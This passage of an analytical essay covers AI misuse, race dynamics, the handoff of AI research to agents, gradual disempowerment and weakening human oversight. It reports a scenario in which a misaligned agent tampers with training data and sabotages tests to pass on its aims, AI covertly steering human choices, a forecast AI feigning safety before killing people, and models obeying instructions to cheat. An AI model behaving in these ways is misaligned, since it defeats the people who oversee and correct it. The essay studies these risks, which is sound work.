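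Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence about markets comes from self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and was open about its results, and it became the leader in safety and did well commercially. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety partly explains these outcomes. Regulators also contributed by taking away Cruise's licence, which the market could not have done alone.

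Social media is their counterexample. Companies have competed to make their feeds more compelling, and neither customers nor regulators have done much to stop them. Researchers still disagree about how much harm a feed does, whereas when a car hits a pedestrian, everyone knows whose car it was. Customers are a decent safeguard where harm is visible and easy to trace, but AI will also have uses where it isn't.

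The market argument, though, does not cover the users who matter most for misuse, namely criminals, giant firms and armies. Customers punish a product that fails them, but an extortionist's agent serves its owner well while harming other people. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. They had already made an exception for a firm so large that it might bring down civilisation before going out of business, and they left military AI out of their analysis.

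### What the law can reach

Where pressure from customers doesn't deter risk-taking, the law can make those who take the risks pay for the harm. American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat companies and mines all once saved money by neglecting safety. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that this ended when regulation forced companies to bear the costs of their negligence. Their current example is aviation, where airlines and manufacturers that add AI must meet existing safety standards or risk penalties from regulators.

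Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, works less well as the harm gets larger. The actor in the earlier example would have to bear at least $1 trillion of the damage before the risky step became unprofitable, and a court cannot collect that from a company worth $50 billion. Economists call such a defendant "judgment-proof". Licences and inspections avoid this weakness because they apply before the harm and do not depend on what the company can pay afterwards.

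Laws may still come too late. The journalist Derek Thompson summarises Narayanan and Kapoor as arguing that new technologies normally go through an early period of chaos over safety before regulation catches up. Steamboat boilers killed many passengers, but the United States survived to pass better laws. A disaster that killed nearly everyone, or a coup whose leader could no longer be removed, would leave no chance to do so.

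The law is also weak against the people most likely to misuse AI on purpose. A thief may live in a country that won't extradite him, and a ruler who commands the police need not fear arrest. Governments could instead try to keep dangerous AI from these people by restricting which models companies may release.

Kapoor and Narayanan have doubts about that too. Nuclear controls have been enormously costly, but they have been at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay they estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions might therefore delay the spread of AI capabilities by only a few months, unless governments also controlled research and publication. They recall that after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, a US senator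 proposed a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

If only a few approved organisations may have powerful AI, fewer thieves can get it, but the heads of those organisations, who are already well placed to attempt a coup, also gain an advantage over everyone else. Wider access has the opposite effects. Narayanan and Kapoor think this trade-off is unavoidable, and they favour wider access because they worry more about what people do with AI than about what a superintelligence might do by itself.

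Their alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Email filters and browser warnings protect against phishing messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Software firms can attack their own products with AI and fix the flaws before attackers find them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan go further, calling resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and arguing that it must become central. They treat alignment as only one of many defences, partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

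Anyone with that expectation accepts that people will be able to give an AI dangerous power. Resilience may deter some thieves by making theft less profitable, but it mainly reduces the damage afterwards. Governments also may not pay for it; Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and that the US government has so far done little about it. And resilience mostly protects institutions from outside attackers, so it is much less help against a ruler who already runs them.

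### Pinker and Alexander on engineers

The psychologist Steven Pinker trusts engineers more than most writers on AI risk do. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that people develop AI as they develop other technology, in small steps, testing it before use and constantly adjusting it for safety. He doubted that designers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to put it in charge without checking how it worked.

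In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the danger much more seriously, challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, apologised for any offence and stood by his view that most scenarios of AI doom are preposterous. One of his arguments is that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can grow into omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. If he is right, no system could work out by thought alone how to defeat every safeguard. It would have to try things, and its overseers might notice.

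In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answers that the case for worry doesn't depend on AI being omniscient. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, later models will be more intelligent still, and nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of human ability. The gains extend across many tasks, since the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts. Alexander adds that Pinker has doubted further progress since about the time of GPT-2, and that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

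Alexander's argument about progress is stronger than Pinker's. Pinker's point about experiment still has some force, because even a brilliant plan for a biological weapon requires materials, equipment and practical skill. But overseers do not always notice an attempt in time to stop it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, where he mocks "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of the forecast's endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people think it is safe and then exterminates them. Pinker also notes that Alexander has put the probability of human extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review of the exchange, Hollis Robbins (2026) reports that Pinker regards AI's reliance on human-made chips and electricity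 as insurance against an apocalypse, whereas Alexander expects people to hand over the power. Robbins sides with Pinker on this point. She also says both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it.

These arguments mostly concern an AI that turns against people in general. Dependence on human-made chips is a weakness for such an AI, at least until it can run the factories. But that dependence doesn't protect anyone from misuse, because the person misusing the AI buys the chips and pays for the electricity. Built-in safeguards don't protect against misuse either. The guard on a circular saw protects the person using it, who normally wants that protection, but a thief who uses an open-source agent to break into shops regards its safeguards as a fault and looks for a version without them.

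Several of Grace's other objections have the same limitation. Grace doubts that a useful AI must pursue its goal by every possible means. An AI trying to make Walmart profitable could plan and forecast like a good executive without developing a way to manipulate everybody's brains. Grace also argues that an AI trained on many examples of human values might learn them about as well as image generators have learned human faces, which they almost never draw without a nose. Most very bad people usually behave because crime isn't in their interest, and an AI with somewhat bad values might do the same, though Grace expects this to work less well for more capable systems.

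All of this makes it less likely that an AI will escape its user's control. An extortionist's agent might stop when the extortionist tells it to, which would prevent some cases of misuse from turning into loss of control. But an AI that reliably does what it is asked is also a better tool for extortion, unless it has learned when to refuse.

### An AI that refuses

The scenarios for AI-enabled coups depend on obedient machines replacing soldiers who might refuse orders. An obvious remedy is to train the machines to refuse as well, so that if a president ordered armed drones to clear a square of protesters, the drones would stay on the ground.

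An AI's refusal to take part could be a stronger check than human conscience in one respect, because every copy of a model has the same training. A plotter who could not corrupt one copy could not corrupt a thousand. But it could also be a weaker check, because an argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade them all. People differ, so in an army of 100,000 somebody will probably object to a massacre or call a journalist.

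At least one developer has written such a refusal into its rules. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models forbids them to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, the military or the economy. The models should refuse, as soldiers and officials could, even if Anthropic gives the order. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains accountable to courts, elections or a free press, and whether those involved act openly. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec are less specific about coups, but in them the company promises not to let its models be used for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life.

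Writing a rule for an AI model doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, AI models carried out most instructions to cheat, although explicitly banning the specific offence helped a good deal. Narayanan and Kapoor think that refusals will always be brittle, because harm depends on circumstances outside the information available to the model. For example, a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or for fraud. Someone planning a coup could likewise divide the work into requests that each have an innocent explanation, asking one copy to schedule troop transport, another to draft an emergency decree and a third to compile the home addresses of judges.

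Giving the model more information would help it judge requests, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would also create new risks, since a system with access to everyone's private data would attract thieves. Their objection is strongest for a chatbot that answers one question at a time. An agent that runs a ministry's logistics for months already has access to a lot of information, and it might well notice that the trucks, the decree and the addresses are connected.

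A more basic difficulty is that letting an AI refuse orders reduces human control over it, yet an AI that obeys every order serves whoever commands it, including a thief or a usurper. An AI that can refuse may also do so wrongly. Suppose a country is invaded, and the government postpones an election and mobilises the army. To the AI, this could look very much like a coup, and if it refused to help, the country might lose the war. After a disputed election, with two people claiming to be president, the AI would have to decide which of them to obey, and would then hold some of the power that refusal was supposed to keep out of the wrong hands.

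The best answer so far is to let an AI refuse to act but not resist correction. An officer can refuse to fire on a crowd and resign without attacking the general. Similarly, an AI could decline an order, explain why, and still let people shut it down or retrain it. Anthropic's constitution takes this approach, asking Claude to object openly and not to lie, sabotage work or escape. People could no longer make the AI do certain things, but they could still stop it, which matters more if the AI might be misaligned.

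The weakness of this solution is that if an AI never resists retraining, whoever controls the training can remove the refusal. Under the constitution, even if thieves have stolen the model or Anthropic's own leadership is engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive, but not fight retraining or shutdown. An AI that did fight might stop a corrupt executive, but it would also stop an honest engineer trying to repair a dangerous fault, and an AI with bad aims would describe that engineer as corrupt. Anthropic's choice therefore looks right, provided that other people can monitor who is training the AI and for what purpose.

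Refusal is therefore most useful against ordinary customers, who cannot retrain a model that runs on its developer's computers. A thief with an open-source model can train the refusal away, and so can the head of an AI project who has replaced the research staff with AI systems. The rules also have gaps. Anthropic states that its constitution applies to its general-access models and that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it, and an army is a likely buyer of a specialised model.

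### How much misuse is left

Some safeguards prevent attempts at misuse, while others only limit the damage. A safeguard that works on a company may have no effect on a thief.

| Safeguard | Thief with an open-source model | Large company | Ruler or head of an AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | No effect if the AI obeys | Fewer attempts | Fewer attempts, except by the desperate |
| Customers | No effect | Fewer attempts where harm is easy to trace | No effect |
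| Liability and regulation | Fewer attempts where police can reach | Fewer attempts | No effect on someone who controls the courts |
| Resilience | Smaller harm, somewhat fewer attempts | Smaller harm | Little effect |
| Built-in safeguards | Little effect, since the thief can remove them | Smaller harm from accidents | Little effect |
| Refusal by the AI | No effect once retrained | Fewer attempts | Fewer attempts, unless they control the training |

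Imperfect safeguards can greatly reduce the risk when combined. If 20 independent actors each have a 5% chance of taking a dangerous step, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Cutting each actor's chance to 0.5% lowers that to about 10%. Three safeguards could achieve this together if self-interest halved each actor's chance, the law halved what was left, and the AI's refusals blocked 60% of the remaining attempts.

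These reductions are invented, and the calculation assumes that every safeguard works equally well on every actor. But all of the safeguards may fail on the same few people, because a ruler who controls the courts may also control the AI's training. If three of the 20 actors keep their original 5% chance of acting, the chance that at least one of the 20 acts is about 21%, and those three account for most of that risk.

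## Giving up control to keep up with rivals

Competition can lead people to delegate control to AI even when they all dislike the result. This can be as dangerous as delegation by an extortionist or a coup leader, who wants something that most other people would stop if they could. One example is the trading firm that dropped human approval of large orders to keep up with faster competitors, assuming those competitors would also have preferred to keep the rule. None of the firms can easily go back, because the first to restore the rule would fall behind the others.

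Many people at frontier companies seem to be in this position. According to IFP, a think tank, more than 1,300 employees of these companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Anthropic's chief executive was among them, according to the newsletter of Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. Yet Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Signing a letter takes little effort, and a limit on everyone's speed may suit whoever is ahead. But people who want to slow down and don't dare to do it alone would also behave this way.

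### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that was published in a journal in 2016, models how much safety remains in such a competition. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of precautions, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

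In the model, every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. No team prefers a disaster to a rival's success, so the model describes competition and not misuse.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know exactly how capable each of them is. The leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen precautions *s*. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own precautions to just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ too. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and that success is worth 1 − *e* to the second team. Overtaking therefore pays when

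*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

A leader whose safety level is above Δ/*e* loses the race, while one whose level is below it takes extra risk for no benefit. The leader therefore sets its safety level at Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, or chooses complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.7 instead, the second team could win by setting its own safety just under 0.5. That would be worth about 0.5 to the second team, compared with 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for letting the leader win. When the leader chooses 0.4, either option is worth about 0.2, so the second team has no reason to lower its safety further. If the enmity is 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of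 disaster rises to 80%, although neither team has become less skilled.

The size of the lead depends partly on luck, so Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range and average the results. They also vary what the teams know. The table uses their formulas, with the range set so that the weakest possible team could only just match the strongest by dropping every precaution.

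| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More enmity and more teams make a disaster more likely in every row. The effect of information is more surprising, because it can raise or lower the risk. A team that knows nothing about its own strength or its rivals' has to weigh each cut in precautions against the chance that it would have won safely anyway. Once it knows that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it has a better reason to gamble. But a leader that can see it is comfortably ahead has room to be careful, so full information is sometimes safer than partial information.

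The risk also depends on the technology. If skill matters much more than skipping precautions, a team gains very little by cutting corners. When the range of capabilities is four times as wide, the chance of disaster for two fully informed teams at an enmity of 1 falls from 67% to 23%.

The model leaves out a great deal, and Armstrong and colleagues mention some of it. Teams might have only vague information about one another, dislike some rivals more than others, or be unsure how safe their own systems are. The model also includes only one race, so teams can't learn from a small accident before a large one. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* suggested adding a government regulator and argued that an AI may have to be safe in some respects to work at all. Waymo's success with self-driving cars fits that argument. Where precautions improve the product, the model's basic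 trade-off weakens or disappears.

The percentages are therefore of little use as forecasts. But in real companies too, a leader's caution probably depends heavily on how close its rivals are and how much it fears their winning. Even a conscientious laboratory may cut corners if a rival is two months behind.

### Delegation inside frontier companies

In the model, safety is a single number, but inside a company a precaution is often a person who has to approve work before it can proceed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from Apollo Research, describes how AI developers are removing these people from their own research. The report defines "handoff" as delegating AI research and development to AI agents inside the company until no human directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any of it.

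Pistillo and colleagues explain the pressure with Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that when people speed up part of a process, the parts they leave alone increasingly limit the whole. Suppose a project takes ten days, eight for coding and experiments and two for people to review the results and decide what to do next. Halving the human part saves 10% of the time. If AI then does the eight days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 days, and halving the human part saves 36%. The better AI gets at the work, the more a company gains by removing the people who remain. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's observation that about 80% of the time in sessions with its Claude models is spent waiting for human input.

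In September 2026 the company published figures on how far this had gone, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, "AI collaborates", agents do large pieces of a task under close human direction. At level 4, "AI leads", they complete most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct the course and approve the result. In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

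IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic got these numbers. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Anthropic was therefore assessing its own work with its own product, although it plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. The method may well be off by several percentage points, but it would have to be very bad to show a rise from 1% to 26% in six months if there had been no increase.

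It is harder to say what the 26% means for control. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues take the increase to mean that companies are handing over important decisions to AI, including safety assessments and whether to deploy a model. They are more cautious in the main text, where they write that decision-making is the least advanced part of handoff and that senior staff still decide whether to take consequential steps. Anthropic's definition also requires people to approve the results of the tasks that Claude leads. The figures are good evidence that companies have delegated most of the work, but only weak evidence that they have delegated the decisions.

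There are early signs that AI companies are handing research and its review over to AI. In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human contribution was to set the direction. Machines also do much of the reviewing. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028.

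The greatest danger they see is a "misalignment cycle". A misaligned agent that helps train its successor could pass on its aims, for example by tampering with the training data, and could sabotage the tests that would reveal them. Each generation would be more capable than the last but no better aligned. The companies would have handed over control through a series of sensible decisions about efficiency, and would not notice that they had lost it. This depends on a misaligned agent passing the tests, which is plausible because, according to Pistillo and colleagues, standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

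The strength of the competitive pressure depends on how much faster delegation makes a company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an eleven-week investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. If the true figure is 2, a rival would do in six months what takes a company at the old pace a year, and few companies could accept that. If it is 1.1, the rival would need about eleven months, a difference most companies could easily tolerate.

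Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In the race model, knowing more about rivals can also increase the danger. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report how much of their review and decision-making they have handed to AI. They allow for confidential reports, which would inform governments without showing companies how close their rivals are.

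### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that similar pressures could make people lose control over society as a whole, even if AI improves only gradually and every system does what its owner asks. They begin with why institutions serve people.

Institutions serve people's interests partly because people force them to, by voting governments out or spending their money elsewhere. But institutions also need people to function. A company needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have practical reasons to keep people educated, healthy and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

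The economy could be the first area where AI ends the dependence on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less and matter less as customers, and companies would increasingly produce for whoever had the money. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to companies that gave AI more freedom. People would also stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, so fewer could do the work if anyone wanted to return to human labour.

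States would change in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to oil-rich countries whose rulers can take less notice of citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could do the same. If AI replaced its staff, it would also lose the restraint they exert when, for example, a soldier refuses an order or a clerk interprets a harsh rule generously. Governments could replace these people without planning a tyranny, because AI would cost less and rival states would be doing the same.

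The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read, and much of what other AI systems read, a harmful idea could keep spreading despite the damage it did to people.

As people became less necessary, their deliberate means of control would weaken too. Strikes would lose their force. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are richer than ever but decide very little. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can no longer afford necessities.

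One objection is that people have found new work after every earlier wave of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over only particular tasks. The calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to know what to calculate, and AI may do both. Their reply is convincing for a superintelligence but less so for the years before one exists, when AI will be much better at some jobs than at others.

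Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might struggle to stop this process even if they noticed it, because a remedy in one place tends to create a weakness in another. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everybody an income, for instance, it would prevent poverty, but citizens would come to depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz adds that restricting how everyone uses AI would be far harder than pausing its development, which already seems beyond governments.

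That shows that the remedies have costs, but not that they fail. Retired people do little paid work and no fighting, yet democracies treat them rather well, partly because they vote. Norway has had a large oil income for decades and remains a democracy. Neither parallel is perfect, because retired people live among workers who expect to grow old, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil. But both suggest that strong institutions can outlive some of the dependence that helped create them, so it is important to strengthen those institutions before AI takes over most work.

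The economist Tyler Cowen raised another difficulty. Mowshowitz understands him to assume that AI systems will have owners who control them, and that the systems could threaten people only by coordinating with each other. Mowshowitz replies that many owners will let their systems act independently because that is more efficient, and that the systems could threaten people without coordinating. An owner who could take back control only by going bankrupt is much like the hospital staff who have a working switch but can't reasonably press it.

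Cowen's point about ownership still matters because some owners may keep real control. In that case, AI would concentrate power among a few people instead of taking it from everyone. The difference might be small for people who owned no AI, but a human elite could at least decide to share its power.

### The argument from inferiority

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* reaches a similar conclusion in five steps, without any theory of why institutions serve people.

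1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore give them most decisions in which competence matters.
3. AI systems will often be able to take other decisions too, by manipulating the situation.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. A future that people do not control will be bad by human standards.

In driving, for example, human control may soon be a disadvantage and become rare. This can happen even if AI's judgement is no better, since being cheaper or faster may be enough. A bank might let AI approve its loans because customers get an answer in a second, even if its loan officers were slightly more accurate.

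The main counterargument, also from AI Impacts, is that people already own software far superior to themselves and have not lost power to it. A driver who lets a navigation app decide every turn has still chosen the destination. Whether AI systems that make most decisions would also control the future therefore depends on which decisions people keep. The Anthropic project in which a person set only the direction fits the comparison with the app. The comparison would fail if agents also chose the research priorities, as Pistillo and colleagues expect, because the staff might no longer know which goals the agents were pursuing or why.

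Keeping the highest-level decisions in human hands may also not be enough to maintain oversight. AI Impacts quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who imagines an eight-year-old inheriting a trillion-dollar company and having to hire an adult to run it. The child has full authority to choose but can't tell an honest candidate from a dishonest one who interviews well.

The third step differs from the rest because an AI that takes decisions nobody gave it causes a loss of control whatever its competitors do. The argument doesn't need this step if people delegate enough on their own. Some people also dispute the last step, because they think AI would govern better and want to hand over the decisions deliberately. But someone who rejects the last step can still accept the first four and conclude that competition will end human control.

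### Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

Competition is most dangerous when losing could mean defeat in war. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for their defence to be at a significant disadvantage to countries that give AI more power. Someone who accepts this could easily go on to claim that a country may need autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval, if its adversaries field them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, likewise expect strategic incentives to lead to the use of more advanced AI, with wider permissions, in some areas of defence.

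There is good reason to believe the claim. A drone that needs an operator's approval before each strike is of little use once the enemy jams the radio link, while one that chooses its own targets can carry on. The outlook is worse under the race model, because enmity between countries at war may be close to 1. It could even be above 1, meaning a country would prefer a disaster to the enemy's victory, a case Armstrong and colleagues left out.

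But both sides can make the same claim, and each then uses the other's preparations to justify its own. A country may also be able to match its enemy's speed without giving a machine much discretion. Navies have long had guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, within limits that the crew sets beforehand. The crew keeps control without approving each shot. This works because a missile approaching a ship at great speed is easy to define as a target. Setting such limits is harder in a town, where a person may be a soldier or a civilian.

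Armies also have a selfish interest in reliability, since they don't want weapons that attack their own side. This should keep the worst systems out of use. It gives armies much less reason to preserve the restraint that comes from soldiers who can refuse orders, because losing that restraint would harm citizens rather than the army, possibly years after the war had ended.

Even bitter rivals sometimes agree to keep people in charge. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The race model can explain why competition didn't prevent this agreement, since it predicts little danger where a team gains almost nothing by dropping precautions. Waiting for a drone operator's approval can lose a battle, but a country whose submarines would survive a first strike can retaliate hours later.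 It therefore gains little by having a machine decide in seconds instead of waiting for its president, and a mistaken launch could destroy it.

The agreement is therefore a poor precedent for weapons that depend on speed. It was also only a statement of principle, without a treaty or inspections, and Biden left office two months later. Neither country can easily check that a person still decides in the other's command systems. If one of them began to doubt that its submarines would survive an attack, it would have a new reason to automate.

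The statement also covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the systems that detect an attack or recommend a response. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning would have even less chance to form an independent judgement.

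## Why human reviewers stop checking

Oversight is nominal when a person is formally responsible for what an AI system does but lacks the evidence, time, skill, authority or motive to change the outcome. A president with ten minutes to answer an AI system's warning has only nominal oversight. An organisation can slide into nominal oversight without cutting any jobs, because reviewers can keep pressing "approve" long after they have stopped checking.

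Gaube and colleagues set out five conditions for effective oversight. The relevant information must reach the overseer, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer must also have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and there must be a workable action with acceptable drawbacks. For example, a radiologist might oversee an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. If the tool doesn't show how uncertain its results are, the radiologist lacks relevant information. If the hospital rewards the number of scans read per hour, the radiologist may notice a doubtful result and accept it anyway. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that two people were officially overseeing it, so each might leave the checking to the other.

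Better technology could meet some of these conditions, for example by displaying uncertainty clearly. But a more reliable AI gives people less reason to check its work and less practice at checking it.

### The price of vigilance

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school call the economic side of this problem the "human-AI contracting paradox". In their research, which Knowledge at Wharton summarises in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an employer wants a person to catch an AI's rare mistakes but can't observe how carefully the person checks. Checking takes effort, and a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will still be right almost every time.

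Suppose a careful check takes $1 worth of the reviewer's time and effort and always finds an error if there is one. If the employer pays only for errors found, the reward for each must be at least $1 divided by the error rate to make checking worthwhile. That is $20 when 5% of outputs are wrong and $1,000 when 0.1% are.

The employer would pay the $1,000 only about once per thousand outputs, so the average cost would still be $1 per output. But the reviewer would have a 37% chance of checking a thousand outputs, finding no errors and earning nothing. The employer would also have to know which outputs the reviewer had corrected. An employer who sees only the finished work has to reward every correct output, including those the AI got right by itself. Each reward must still be $1,000, because checking makes a difference only when the AI is wrong.

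| Share of outputs that are wrong | Smallest reward that makes checking worthwhile | Average cost per output if the employer pays for errors found | Average cost per output if the employer pays for correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20 | $1 | $20 |
| 1% | $100 | $1 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1 | $1,000 |

At an error rate of 0.1%, paying for correct outputs makes sense only if each error does at least $1 million of damage, though checking is worth the effort at $1,000. Between those two figures, a sensible employer gives up checks worth making. Bastani and Cachon conclude that such employers may delay adopting the AI, rely on it entirely and accept its failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

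Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any payment rule based only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of motivating reviewers to check rises without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. More complicated rules of this kind may slow the rise but can't cap the cost. Random spot checks don't help, because an employer who inspects and pays for only one output in ten has to make each reward ten times as large.

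Planting errors helps. If the employer inserts a known mistake into 5% of outputs and pays the reviewer $20 for each one caught, checking is worthwhile for the reviewer however reliable the AI is, and the employer pays an average of $1 per output. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-ray scans of harmless luggage. Yin and colleagues warn that planted errors have to resemble the AI's natural ones, or reviewers may learn to recognise them. This seriously limits the method for overseeing a very capable system, which may make kinds of errors that people haven't thought of and so can't plant.

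Bastani and Cachon suggest paying explicitly for vigilance and having people decide when to trust the AI instead of checking everything. They also recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so reviewers know where to look. There is some evidence that better incentives work. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an image-classification experiment with 180 people, dynamic incentives made participants rely less on AI advice and improved the results, while static incentives encouraged them to game the scheme.

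### Trusting the machine against the evidence

Even a reviewer with a good reason to check may defer to the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as AI-generated. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort.

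*Thinking Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) measured how much people defer to AI. In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. About a third worked alone. The rest could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others. Participants who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give the correct answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one, and they were about 12 percentage points more confident than people without it.

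Shaw and Nave acknowledge that following a usually reliable adviser can be sensible. Participants in this experiment also had no feedback showing that the chatbot was often wrong. In a later experiment with 450 people, half received a 20-cent bonus and were told immediately whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, this raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%, though they still accepted most of it.

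Feedback matters even more when people use the same system repeatedly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with an AI. For some participants, the AI argued for the right answer in each of the first four conversations, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation adjusted their trust well. In the fifth conversation, the AI with the good record persuaded them 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people trusted an AI that had always been right no more than one that had always been wrong.

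A reviewer can learn when to distrust an AI, provided that someone knows the right answer and reveals it soon. This is easy with a logic puzzle but much harder with a research plan whose flaws may take years to appear, or with a system that no available expert can match.

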